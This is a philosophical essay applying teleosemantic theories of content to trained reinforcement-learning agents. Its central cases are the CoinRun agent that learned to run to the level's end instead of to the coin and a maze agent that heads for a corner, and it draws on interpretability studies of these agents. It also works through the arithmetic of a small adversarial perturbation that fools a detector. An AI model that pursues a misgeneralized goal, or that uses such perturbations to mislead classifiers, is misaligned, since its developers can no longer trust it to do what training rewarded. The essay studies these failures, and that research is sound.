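Neander accepts that selection is causal but points out that this still leaves too many candidates. She imagines a gene in antelopes that alters the shape of their haemoglobin. This improves their uptake of oxygen, which lets them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture makes them healthier and more likely to survive. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, since each of them, unlike the heart's thump, is part of the causal chain that leads to survival.

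The CoinRun agent's steering state has a similar chain. It responded to the wall and made the character move right, the character touched the coin, and the contact triggered the reward. The wall is a link in this chain because the agent would not have moved right without it, even though the reward did not depend on the wall directly. The problem would remain even if the coin and the wall had not always occurred together, because both would still have contributed to the successes.

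The consumer-based view has a principled way to exclude the wall, which Artiga spells out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. We take it as given that the state occurred and look for what else explains why its user succeeded. This rules out causes that mattered only because they produced the state. Once the agent was moving right, the presence of a wall did nothing more for it, but the presence of a coin did. Neander instead looks for what selection shaped the mechanism to respond to when it produced the state. Her rule picks out the link between the state and its cause, while the consumer-based rule picks out the link between the state and its user's success. The history of selection contains both links and gives no reason to prefer either rule.

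### Two training runs with identical weights

The two rules can give very different verdicts, as the earlier example of a faulty reward function shows. One run rewards touching the coin, and the other rewards reaching the last square, where the coin always lies. The case is invented, and the verdicts follow from the theories' definitions, not from anything Millikan or Neander wrote about networks.

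Both runs start with the same weights and use the same random numbers to generate levels and choose actions. If their weights are the same after n episodes, then in the next episode the two agents see the same images and take the same actions. The character reaches the coin and the last square at the same moment, so the total reward, G, is also the same. Under the policy-gradient rule, the change in each weight depends only on the current weights, the images, the actions and G. The weights are therefore still the same after n + 1 episodes, and so on to the end of training.

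The reward conditions only need to agree in situations the character gets into. A character that jumped over the coin into the last square might earn the 10 in one version and not in the other, but this makes no difference if it never happens during training. Any finished run is therefore compatible with an unlimited number of reward functions.

On the consumer-based view, the two agents still have different goals. On Neander's view, the steering state represents the end of the level in both agents, because the same things caused it and training strengthened the same responses. Her theory does not cover goals, but if we add the rule that an agent aims for what it detects and approaches, the two agents have the same goal.

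The best defence of the consumer-based verdict is that two networks can be identical inside and still differ in content. Most proponents of teleological theories already accept this for physical replicas of people or animals, and Neander's theory implies it too. Suppose that in a third run the object at the end of each level were a locked door that looked exactly like the wall on the screen. The weights would again be the same, but training would have shaped this network to respond to doors. Neander therefore can't object that the consumer-based view lets content depend on facts outside the network. The two views differ on whether the relevant outside facts are those that lead to the state or those that follow from the action.

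A defender can add that the goals would matter if training continued. After someone moved the coin, the updates would weaken one agent's tendency to run to the end and leave the other's intact. But this difference would come from the reward function. If the designers freeze the weights, the agents will behave identically given the same levels and random numbers.

The best reply on Neander's side is that the supposed difference in goals doesn't explain anything either agent does. The reward functions really are different, but we can state that as a fact about training without attributing different goals to the agents. The consumer-based theorist will say that the difference in goals explains why running past the coin is a failure for one agent and not for the other. But we can explain this without mentioning content, by saying that the first agent failed by the standard its training rewarded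 and the second did not.

A small change to the case makes the consumer-based view harder to defend. Suppose that the program gives the reward of 10 if the character touches the coin *or* reaches the last square, and that every success in training met both conditions. If the program checks for the coin first and stops if that condition is met, touching the coin caused every reward. If the two lines of code are in the opposite order, reaching the last square did. It is hard to believe that an agent's goal could depend on the order of two lines in a program that it never had access to. Saying instead that the goal is to reach *the coin or the end* gives up the rule that only the actual cause of the reward counts.

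Another response is to drop the appeal to history. The forum discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman* concerns an imaginary exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. One participant is willing to say that the duplicate's thoughts have meaning because they are still well understood as optimized to match the world, much as a desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. Another objects that this departs from teleosemantics, since the history of optimization no longer constitutes the content. The ahistorical version would give the agents from the two runs the same goal. But that goal would have to depend on their current behavior, which fits "go right" better than "get the coin".

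### What an ascription of content should explain

Carolyn Price, whose theory resembles Millikan's, agrees with her about the kimu. She thinks the point of ascribing contents is to make behaviour reasonable, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sun rise. One could reply that many people climb hills to watch the sun rise. Her reading also makes the kimu's behaviour around the flag harder to understand, because they walk into a crowd of the snorf they supposedly want to avoid. She can only say that they cannot represent snorf correctly when something red is nearby.

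Neander and Peter Schulte think that contents should instead help explain how an animal perceives things. According to mainstream theories of vision, a visual system represents an object's invisible properties only after representing its visible surface. If the frog's visual state represents *food* and nothing else, the representation of the visible surface is missing. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) calls the appeal to intuitions about frogs a dubious strategy and proposes an empirical test for theories of content.

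But some behaviour is hard to understand without the content that Price would ascribe. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, discuss the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that 40% of the insects that look like this are bees and 60% are droneflies, and that each kind triggers the same state in a predator 60% of the time. The state then occurs more often with droneflies than with bees. But if the state meant *dronefly*, it would not explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that the state must mean something like *bee* or *dangerous animal*.

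They are arguing against theories that base content on statistics alone. Neander can instead say that the state represents a certain bee-like appearance, and that predators avoid it because insects that looked like that stung their ancestors. This kind of explanation works about as well for the predators' refusal as it does for why kimu climb hills. But the reason for the behaviour then lies in the history of the species, and the individual animal doesn't have that reason.

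In CoinRun, interpreting the agent's behaviour as reasonable supports the coin as its goal less than one might expect. While the coin is at the end of the level, the agent's movements make sense if it wants the coin and thinks the coin is to the right, but they also make sense if it wants to get to the end. Once the coin has moved, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. To keep saying that it wants the coin, we have to add that it can't recognise coins, or that recognising one doesn't affect where it thinks the coin is. With either assumption, the agent is much less reasonable than the one we set out to describe.

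People who work with trained agents need both kinds of explanation. They need to know that the steering state responds to the wall to find out which connections to change, and they need to know about the coin to find out whether the agent is still doing what training rewarded. The two explanations conflict only if both are supposed to determine the single content of the same state.

### Attempts at a compromise

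Nicholas Agar proposes that a representation's content includes everything that contributed to selection, so the frog represents *small, dark, moving food*. In CoinRun, the counterpart would be *a coin next to the end wall*. When someone moves the coin away from the wall, the level contains no such thing, so the agent has made a mistake.

Artiga objects that this makes contents determinate but implausible. If we included everything, a dragonfly that hunts mosquitoes would represent something like a black, small, nutritious, non-poisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito. Neander has remarked that a theory on which every mental state means *Today is Tuesday* would be determinate too. Agar's solution is also less natural in CoinRun than in the frog's case, because one fly can be both small and nutritious, while the coin and the end wall are separate objects. The agent's goal would become *to reach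 a coin next to the end wall*, which would give it no reason to want a coin anywhere else.

Manolo Martinez looks instead at why the features occur together. As Artiga describes it, Martinez's proposal uses *homeostatic property clusters*, groups of properties that keep occurring together because an underlying mechanism maintains them. A mosquito's size, DNA and nutritional value form such a cluster. The content of a state is the smallest cluster that includes all the properties the state has the function of indicating, so the dragonfly represents a mosquito.

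In CoinRun, the level generator kept the coin and the wall together, so the content would be the whole arrangement at the end of a level. This doesn't clearly settle whether an end wall without a coin is still what the state represents after the coin has moved, because a member of a cluster can lack one of its usual properties, as a mosquito without wings does. Artiga also objects that the proposal doesn't exclude patterns of light from the cluster, and that a simple property such as redness may not form a cluster at all.

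Artiga's own solution is to take the features that explain the consumer's success and identify the content with the one that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, nutritious and able to fly, but being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. For a honeybee that collects water to cool its hive, the content is *water*, because being H₂O explains why the substance is liquid and evaporates. The method does not always give a single answer. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, so Artiga accepts a somewhat disjunctive content for them, roughly "bug".

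This version keeps the consumer-based verdict on CoinRun as long as the wall is not among the features that explain the agent's success. The only candidates are then properties of the coin, and being the coin explains the others. But if "the end of the level" is also a candidate, the method gives that as the content, since the generator put the coin there because it is the end. For the kimu, the result would be stranger: B might mean *hilltop*, which neither Pietroski nor Millikan suggested, because being on a hilltop explains both why there is something red to see and why there are no snorf. Artiga's method therefore depends on a prior decision about which features to include, and the two views disagree about that decision.

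Shea also requires the consumer to exploit information that the state carries. Suppose a coin is placed to the agent's left or right at random, and a certain state always sends the agent right, so the agent is rewarded half the time. "The coin is to the right" would explain every success, so Millikan's theory might make it the state's content. Shea's requirement excludes this content because the state carries no information about the coin's position. The probability that the coin is to the right is ½ whether or not the state occurs.

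Shea's requirement that a state carry information allows the coin in CoinRun to be the content even though the network does not detect it. The requirement is for a correlation, not a causal link, and in training the steering state correlated perfectly with a coin to the right. Shea also looks for the correlation whose role in explaining the system's success is *unmediated*. The correlation with the wall explains why the agent reached coins only if we add that coins were next to walls, while the correlation with the coin explains it without that addition. By this reasoning, the content is the coin, as on Millikan's theory.

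Other accounts that tie representation to use also fail to rule out goals the network cannot detect. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful, whether its format is usable and whether the system uses it. During training, the steering state could pass all of these tests with respect to the coin, even if the network could not detect coins. The state carried information about where the coin was, and later layers used it to steer the agent there. Only a requirement like Neander's, that the coin make a causal difference to the state, rules out the coin as what the state represents.

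We could instead accept the indeterminacy, as Bergman (2021) does for some representations. There would then be no fact about whether the steering state was mistaken when the coin moved. This may be acceptable for one state in a frog or a network, but it is less satisfactory for a goal, because we would also have to give up asking whether the agent had achieved it.

### Describing the wall and directing the agent to the coin

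Perhaps each view is right about one half of a pushmi-pullyu representation, Millikan's term for a state that both describes the world and directs behaviour. Neander's theory would give the content of the description, and Millikan's the content of the directive. The steering state would then represent the end of the level as being to the right, and direct the agent to touch the coin.

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's idea to an artificial network. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for words. Mallory argues that each list both describes and directs, and that it describes the kind of context its word appears in. Since the algorithm learns from those contexts, this example doesn't show whether a state can describe or direct something that a network never detects.

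When the state is split in this way, the description explains how the network gets from pixels to movement, and the directive explains what the movement was good for. The split also makes sense of the kimu at the flag. They correctly see that something red is there, but by going to it they fail to do what climbing was selected to do.

Pietroski would probably object that the kimu now have a directive to avoid animals they know nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about Papineau's theory of desire, that a person may want sex and not babies even if the babies are what mattered for fitness. Splitting the state therefore confines the problem of undetected contents to directives but doesn't remove it.

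Undetectable content is a less serious problem for goals than for descriptions. A description of something the system can't detect has no part in explaining how the system works. But a goal is a directive, which sets a standard for what happens afterwards, and an agent can meet or miss that standard without being able to tell which. Millikan's hoverfly has purposes that it does not represent at all. Descriptions have no equivalent, since an unrepresented description would not be a description.

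When a hen calls her chicks to food, the truth of the call's description explains why following its directive works. Splitting the CoinRun agent's state removes this connection. The description could be true, and the agent could do exactly what the state made it do, and it would still miss the coin. To explain its earlier successes, we have to add that coins were next to walls, which no part of the state represents. Millikan would see this as a reason to put the coin back into the description. Neander can reply that animals rely on many regularities they don't represent, such as the kimu's safety on hilltops.

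For the two runs with identical weights, the split gives a more moderate result than the consumer-based view on its own. Both agents describe their surroundings in the same way, and their descriptions remain true when the coin moves. Only their directives differ, with one agent directed to touch the coin and the other to reach the end. It is reasonable for the directives to differ, because the runs differed only in which outcome earned the reward. But if the program rewards either outcome, the directive may still depend on the order of two lines of code.

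## Whether the content is an object or a pattern of pixels

The CoinRun agent receives only images, so a coin or a wall can affect it only through pixels. A theory that bases content on causes therefore has to explain why a state inside the agent represents an object in the game and not the patch of pixels that the object produces.

Suppose an agent trained with coins in varied places and learned to fetch them. Varying the places keeps this question separate from the dispute over the coin and the wall. Suppose also that one of the agent's units, the coin unit, is active whenever a coin is in view. This unit could represent the coin, the yellow patch on the screen or a pattern of activity in the layer below.

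Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. When a toad sees a worm, the problem is to explain why the toad's state is about the worm and not about the image on its retina. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates this from the dispute about whether the state means *worm*, *food* or *small, elongated, moving thing*. Everyone in that dispute agrees that the state is about the worm, but they disagree about which of the worm's properties it represents.

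Identifying a state's content with whatever it statistically depends on most strongly, as some theories do, will not solve the problem. Artiga and Sebastián object that this puts the content too close to the input. A brain region that responds to faces will normally depend more strongly on earlier stages of the visual system than on faces.

In a network, we can prove that the coin never wins such a comparison. Let C be whether a coin is in view, X the image and R the activity of the coin unit. Since C affects R only through X,

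I(R; C) ≤ I(R; X)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much one variable reveals about another. The image fixes R exactly, so the right-hand side is as large as it can be, and the coin can at best tie with the image.

If the unit represented whatever pattern activated it, it could also never misrepresent anything. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability research, criticizes most of this research for not addressing misrepresentation.

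### Dretske's bacteria

Dretske illustrated the problem in 1986 with marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field and so direct the bacteria down, away from oxygen, which is toxic to them, and toward sediment that has almost none. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them.

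According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error. The magnets seem to have indicated safe water where there was none, but the bacteria find oxygen-free water only by detecting magnetic north, so selection favoured detecting both. If the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they performed it perfectly.

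A second detector would not help, because if the bacteria could also find oxygen-free water by the dimming of the light, their state might represent *local magnetic north or reduced light*. Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn to recognise them by smell as well. No fixed list of stimuli covers everything that could come to trigger the rat's state, but all of these stimuli are ways to detect the snake.

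Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that conditioning ends at death, so the list of stimuli is then complete and we can say that the state represented *this sight, that sound or that smell*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Loewer considered also counting the routes an animal could have learned, but was unsure whether this would work. Requiring learning also seems to deny clear contents to innate perceptual systems. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for content in general, only for content that explains behaviour.

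Artefacts can avoid the problem because they have designers. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, discusses Dretske's example of a speedometer that registers only how fast an axle turns. On Dretske's view, it still represents the car's speed because its makers designed it to. If someone fits larger tyres without recalibrating it, it will be in error because it will show too low a speed. But nobody designed the coin unit to represent anything in particular, so the network can't avoid the problem this way.

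### One input channel and frozen weights

A policy network that receives only images could still meet Dretske's requirement. As Garson points out, Dretske allowed that different signs of the same thing could come through a single sense. For example, an agent could learn to recognise coins by their colour in some levels and by their outline in others.

Freezing the weights has the same effect as death in Loewer's objection, since the network can no longer learn new signs. The number of possible signs was also finite from the start. A screen of 64 × 64 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, can show 256^12,288 different images, and the coin unit responds to some fixed subset of them. But an animal has a finite number of receptors too, so having finitely many signs can't prevent a state from representing a distant object.

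Garson's defence of Dretske suggests a better answer to Loewer. Garson holds that the function of the rat's state was always to respond to whatever the rat's learning mechanism recruited, rather than to a finite list of stimuli. The rat's death doesn't change what function the state had, and by the same reasoning neither does freezing an agent's weights.

The training algorithm is the network's counterpart to the rat's learning mechanism. If the designers had redrawn the coins in blue halfway through training, the algorithm could have connected the blue patches to the coin unit, because that unit already led to the right movements. But the algorithm recruits any sign that helps to earn reward, and in the original CoinRun levels, new signs of the wall would have worked as well as new signs of the coin. Dretske's answer can therefore explain why the content is an object in the game rather than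 a pattern of pixels on the screen, but not whether that object is the coin or the wall.

### Responding to one thing by responding to another

Neander accepts that a visual system has the function of responding to every link in the causal chain. The toad responds to a worm by responding to light, and she holds that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another is selected for doing both. Her basic condition therefore gives the toad's state several contents, and she needs a further rule to choose between them.

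In Garson's version of her rule, if Q carries information about C but C does not carry information about Q, the content is C. A worm-shaped image on the retina carries the information that a worm is there, but a worm does not guarantee an image, since the toad may be in the dark.

The rule runs into trouble when we apply it to the chain that leads to the coin unit:

- **From the layer below to the screen.** The weights are fixed and the network has no noise, so a yellow patch always produces the corresponding pattern in the layer below. If the detector is reliable, the pattern also occurs only when there is a patch. Each carries information about the other, and the rule gives no verdict.
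- **From the screen to the game.** A yellow patch guarantees a coin, but a coin may lie beyond the edge of the screen, so the rule favours *coin* over *patch*. If the candidate is *coin in view*, though, the program draws a patch every time, and there is no verdict here either.
- **From the coin to the random number that placed it.** The number fixes the coin's position, but many other numbers would have put the coin in the same place. The rule therefore gives no reason to move the content back to the number.

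In a computer without noise, then, the asymmetry that the rule relies on often disappears. We can avoid this by stating the rule in terms of means and ends, as Neander's remark about doing one thing by doing another suggests. The network responds to coins *by* responding to yellow patches, and not the other way round. This remains true even if coins and patches are perfectly correlated, so the content is the coin.

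The same reasoning does not extend to the random number, even though the network responds to that number by responding to the coin's position. The network would have earned the same reward if someone had placed the coin in the same spot by hand. Responding to the number added nothing to the reward beyond what responding to the position earned, so training did not shape the network to do it.

### Potassium and constancy

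Garson reports Schulte's counterexample to Neander's rule. In it, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads catch these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. The colour carries information about the potassium, so the rule implies that the toad's state represents potassium-rich things. But Neander holds that perceptual states represent visible surfaces and not hidden properties.

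A similar case would arise in CoinRun if the program gave each coin a hidden value and drew coins worth 10 in gold and worthless coins in grey. A unit that responds to gold coins would then represent *worth 10*. Restating the rule in terms of means and ends doesn't help, because the network detects the value by detecting the colour.

Neither case implies that the content is the image, however. Garson points out that we already agree that the toad's state is about the insect, and are asking which property the state attributes to the insect. The counterexample is a stronger objection to Neander's claim about surfaces than to her claim that perception is about distant objects.

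Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, offers a different solution based on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to respond in a stable way to one feature of an object while the stimulation changes. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Schulte's example of a toad looking at an object 1 cm high. The same cells respond whether the object is far away and its image on the retina is 2° high, or close and the image is 32° high. The object is present in every case, although the retinal pattern varies.

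Schulte completes his account with two more conditions. The first rules out the reading on which the cells represent a long list of retinal patterns. It requires the content to be the *least disjunctive* of the state's normal causes, meaning the one that least resembles a list of alternatives. If several causes are equally disjunctive, the second condition selects the most immediate. The toad's state therefore represents the insect's red color and not its potassium.

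Garson replies that constancy is only one way of getting from many stimuli to a single state. Schulte's argument for constancy is one Dretske had already given for all such ways, including those that combine sight with sound. Garson also thinks the condition about disjunctions is ad hoc. Dretske did not need to add a principle to his theory, because he observed that some animals can keep learning new routes.

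In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) argues that these criticisms fail and rejects Garson's alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls it controversial whether a capacity to learn new routes would solve the problem. Schulte's proposal is easier to apply to a frozen network, since we can change how a coin looks and see whether the coin unit stays active, without asking what the network might have learned.

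### What training would have to vary

Schulte's argument requires that a species' ancestors used their capacity for constancy, not just that they had it. Balthazar imagines a species that always lived under the same lighting, so an object of a given colour always sent the same light to the eye. The species' visual system might have been able to cope with other lighting, but the object and that particular light were both present whenever the system helped an ancestor, so both count as normal causes of the resulting state.

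A network's history is its training. Varying the backgrounds during training teaches the network to ignore them, but it doesn't provide the necessary changes in stimulation, because the coin's own pixels stay the same. If the program always draws the coin in the same way, the same yellow disc is on the screen every time the coin unit helps to earn reward.

Schulte's conditions then seem to yield the wrong content. *A yellow disc somewhere on the screen* is no more disjunctive than *a coin*, and it is the more immediate cause, so the condition that excluded potassium would make it the content.

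To make the coin the content, designers would have to vary how the coin itself looks, for example by changing its size, colour and lighting, turning it or partly hiding it. With enough variety, the concept *coin* would cover all the cases, while no simple description of the pixels would do so.

Balthazar doubts that constancy solves the problem even then, because constancy mechanisms may themselves rely on something in the stimulus that stays the same. His example is a simple visual system that treats the brightest region it sees as white. A white surface reflects all the light that falls on it, and a grey surface next to it reflects half:

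| Light on white | Light on grey | White sends to the eye | Grey sends to the eye | What looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | the white surface |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | the white surface |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | the grey surface |

When the light dims evenly, the white surface still looks white, which is an example of constancy. But whenever the system gets this right, the white surface also produces the brightest region in the stimulus, so the content could still be either *white* or *brightest region*.

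The activity of a unit in a policy network is a function of the pixels, so every constancy in the network depends on the image in a similar way. The images that activate a unit always share some property, even if it is only that they activate it. This property is simple if the coin always looks the same, but if the network recognises coins in any light and from any angle, it may be too complicated for anyone to state without mentioning coins. On Schulte's account, then, the coin becomes a better candidate for the content as training gets more varied, but there is no sharp point at which it replaces the pattern of pixels.

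Tyler Burge, whom de Sá Pereira discusses, holds the stronger view that a sensory state without constancies represents nothing and only *registers information*. We can fully explain what the bacteria do by saying that they react to magnetic fields, without calling their states accurate or inaccurate. By the same reasoning, an agent that had only ever responded to one unvarying yellow disc would represent neither the disc nor the coin.

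De Sá Pereira agrees with Burge about the bacteria, but argues that functions can still explain content where there are perceptual constancies. A tiger has to keep track of a deer as the distance and the light change, and its hunts would rarely succeed if it represented its prey inaccurately. This gives some support to a teleosemantic account of networks with varied training, but not of every network that earns reward.

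### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong output. Researchers have made such inputs for image classifiers and for policy networks that play video games. The changes can be too small for a person to notice.

A simple detector shows how this is possible. Suppose that it computes a score z = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where each input xᵢ is a colour value between 0 and 1, and reports a coin with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If we raise each input by ε where its weight is positive, and lower it by ε where its weight is negative, the score goes up by

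ε · Σ |wᵢ|

With the 12,288 inputs of a 64 × 64 screen, weights with an average size of 0.01, and ε = 0.01, the score rises by about 1.23. If the score was −0.6 before, the probability of reporting a coin rises from 35% to 65%, although no colour value has changed by more than a hundredth of its range.

Neander's test for what a response depends on, which Balthazar sets out, seems to support the view that the detector was never about coins. A cause produces a response in virtue of being D and not in virtue of being Q if D without Q would have produced the response and Q without D would not. Let D be the presence of a coin and Q the pattern of pixels that activates the unit. We can alter the image so that the unit stays inactive while a coin is in view, or activates when there is none, and both results favour the pixel pattern over the coin.

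But the test would give the same result for a toad. Covering its eyes would silence its prey-detecting cells in front of a worm, and projecting the right image onto its retina would activate them without a worm. If this showed that content is about the input, no animal could see anything beyond its own retina. The test is useful for choosing between properties of one object, such as a worm's shape and its nutritional value, but not between links in a causal chain, because it will always select the nearest link.

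An adversarial example is therefore like the bar magnet beside the bacteria. It shows what the mechanism is sensitive to, but we have to look at training to learn what that sensitivity was for. The alteration may imitate a faint texture that accompanied coins in the training images and helped the agent find them. The texture would then be one of the signs that training shaped the network to use in detecting coins. If sensitivity to the texture never helped the agent, the response is an accident. In either case, the unit can still represent coins and be mistaken about the altered image.

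Adversarial examples are stronger evidence against constancy. If a unit stops activating after an imperceptible change in the image, its response to the coin is not very stable. Still, constancy comes in degrees, as Balthazar says, and the system that treats the brightest region as white would be wrong in many natural scenes. For Schulte, what matters is which variations occurred while the unit was acquiring its function. If the designers include altered images in training, the network has to recognise coins despite the alterations, and this form of constancy becomes part of its history.

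### What the consumer needed from the image

Millikan's theory seems to avoid the distality problem, because frogs get nourishment from flies, not from light or retinal images. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, describes her reading of the bacteria, on which their magnets direct them away from oxygen rather than towards north. Similarly, the CoinRun agent got no reward for a yellow patch on the screen unless there was a coin.

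However, the frog would not have snapped if the fly had reflected no light, so light was among the conditions for its success. Millikan's theory can leave out constant background conditions such as gravity, and in CoinRun this excludes the fact that the screen works. But it does not exclude the yellow patch, which comes and goes with the coin unit's activity.

Millikan can exclude the patch by the same rule that excluded the wall, taking it as given that the state occurred and asking what else its user needed. Suppose a fault activates the coin unit when there is no patch on the screen, but a coin happens to be in the right place. The agent still gets the reward if its next move takes it to the coin, whereas the same move gets no reward if there is a patch but no coin in the game.

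A run to the coin usually takes many moves, and the agent chooses each one from a new image. The agent needs the later images to produce its later states, so they aren't an extra requirement, beyond the coin, for the earlier ones. Asking the same question about each later state gives the same result. The consumer-based view therefore identifies the coin as the content more directly than the informational view does, and without requiring varied training.

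Millikan's later work gives the input a larger role, though. In reply to the objection about infected flies, she says that a frog's state could mean *uninfected food* only if its visual system were sensitive to nearer states that carried this information, and no such states exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this departs from her original theory.

If we apply the same restriction to networks, the pixels limit what a state can represent, but they are not what it represents. For example, if a coin had a hidden value that made no difference to the image, that value could not be part of the coin unit's content. The restriction does not clearly rule out the coin as the content of the original agent's steering state, because in training the image of the wall carried information about where the coin was.

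### Whether a simulated coin is an object

All of this assumes that there is a coin for the network to represent. CoinRun contains a record in the computer's memory of where the coin is and a program that uses this record to draw a yellow patch, but it contains no metal disc.

The program's record of the coin is enough to make the coin a distal object for a theory of content. The record comes earlier in the causal chain than the image, and it can exist when the coin is off the screen and no patch of pixels shows it. It also affects the reward separately from the image, since the program checks whether the character has touched the coin, not what colour the pixels are. If someone painted a yellow disc onto the image, the agent could run to it and get no reward. Neither branch of teleosemantics requires an object to be made of any particular material.

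On the computer running the game, the coin consists of electrical charges in a memory chip, which are not a further link behind it. Whether the coin unit represents the coin or the charges is therefore a question about how to describe a single object, like the choice between *worm* and *food*. There is a good reason to prefer *coin*. If training runs on several machines, or the program stores the coin's record at a different address each time, the relevant charges vary from level to level, but the coin's position in the game explains the reward in every case.

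The answer would be different in an environment that kept no record of objects. Suppose a neural network generates each image from the previous images and the agent's last action, and another program gives a reward whenever the character's pixels overlap a yellow patch. When the patch leaves the screen, there may be no fact about where the coin is. The rewarded condition is a pattern of pixels, so even on Millikan's theory the coin unit would represent the patch.

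## What has been found inside trained agents

Neander's verdict on CoinRun depended on the assumption that the state steering the agent responds to the end wall and not to coins. Researchers can test such assumptions by recording a network's activations, changing them, and watching what the agent does. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams did this with agents that played CoinRun or solved mazes. In 2025, others found plans inside agents that play the box-pushing game Sokoban.

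### Present, used and decisive

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact about the environment off a network's activations. If the probe works, the activations carry information about that fact, but this can depend on a correlation that holds only in training. In the version of the corridor network that never receives the coin's side as an input, a probe can still read that side off the score every time during training, because the wall is always on the same side. If we then place the coin at random, the same probe is right only half the time.

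An *intervention* changes an input or an activation to see whether the output changes. In the version of the corridor network that receives both sides, moving the coin away from the wall slightly lowers the score in the wall's direction, so the network uses the coin. But the agent still nearly always goes to the wall. We need a decoupled test to find out which feature it follows.

Baker and colleagues point out that a state can contain highly relevant, easily readable information and still have no effect on behaviour. Information can also be present in a form that is hard to use. The output of the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to do a lot more processing to extract it. Similarly, a powerful enough probe could find the coin in CoinRun's raw pixels before the network has processed them.

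In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make the related argument that correlations between models cannot determine what a state represents. Some researchers claim that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality, on the evidence that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren cite a finding that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this. They recommend identifying the vehicles, finding out what they cause inside the model, and explaining how they contribute to success and failure.

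### A coin detector in an agent that runs past coins

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a network they had trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps, with the coin always at the end of the level. They focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image. They grouped the layer's channels into a few features and looked at which parts of the screen activated each feature most. One feature responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws, enemies and long left-facing walls.

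They also calculated how much each feature contributed to the critic's estimate of success. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network had mistaken a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Both branches of teleosemantics can count this as an error. On Neander's view, training shaped the feature to respond to coins, and on Millikan's, the critic's estimate could be right only if a coin was there. But the shape was next to a wall, so the feature may really have detected coins in their usual surroundings.

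The game painted the character's speed into the top left corner of each image, and the coin feature was also strongly active there when the character was running right at full speed. The feature's content need not be *coin or full speed*, because later layers can tell the two apart by their position on the screen. It is therefore better to treat the feature's activity at a particular position as the vehicle, rather than the feature as a whole.

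Measuring how much a feature contributes does not show which feature would have more effect if the coin moved. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same result in training, but a coin by itself would add three times as much in the second case.

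Hilton and colleagues tested whether the network used its features by editing the weights so that later layers ignored one of them. They then counted how many of 10,000 levels the agent failed because of each hazard.

| Version | Failed because of a buzzsaw | Failed because of an enemy moving left | Failed because of an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
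| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent much worse at avoiding buzzsaws and hardly affected anything else, so the policy used that feature. But making the buzzsaws invisible hurt the agent's performance far more, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

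Neither edit concerned coins. When other researchers later ran the published network on levels with moved coins, it kept moving right and ignored any coin it didn't run into. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the painted speed, so the coin's position was not the only change. This agent had a coin detector that affected its critic, but something else determined where it went.

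Pietroski's objection is therefore weaker here than in the kimu case. On Millikan's theory, this agent's goal is the coin, which the network can at least detect. Neander's theory still assigns contents to the detector and the steering state separately. The detector can represent coins even if the steering state represents the end of the level, and its content doesn't transfer to a steering state that doesn't respond to it.

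The study also bears on whether these contents are objects or patterns of pixels. Hilton and colleagues found that clear features emerged only when they trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and between 70% and 96% in networks trained on 100,000. These ratings were subjective, and the team describes its hypothesis that diverse training produces interpretable features as "highly unproven". But training varied the positions of objects much more than their appearance, and the team suspects that the network recognised objects by small configurations of pixels. On Schulte's account, which requires varied stimulation, this weakens the case that the coin feature represents a coin.

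### Corners, gems and keys

Alongside CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues ran experiments in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This makes sense, because heading for the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese when the region is small.

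The theories apply to the corner as they did to the end of the CoinRun level. On the consumer-based view the goal is the cheese, while on Neander's view a steering state that responded to the corner represents the corner.

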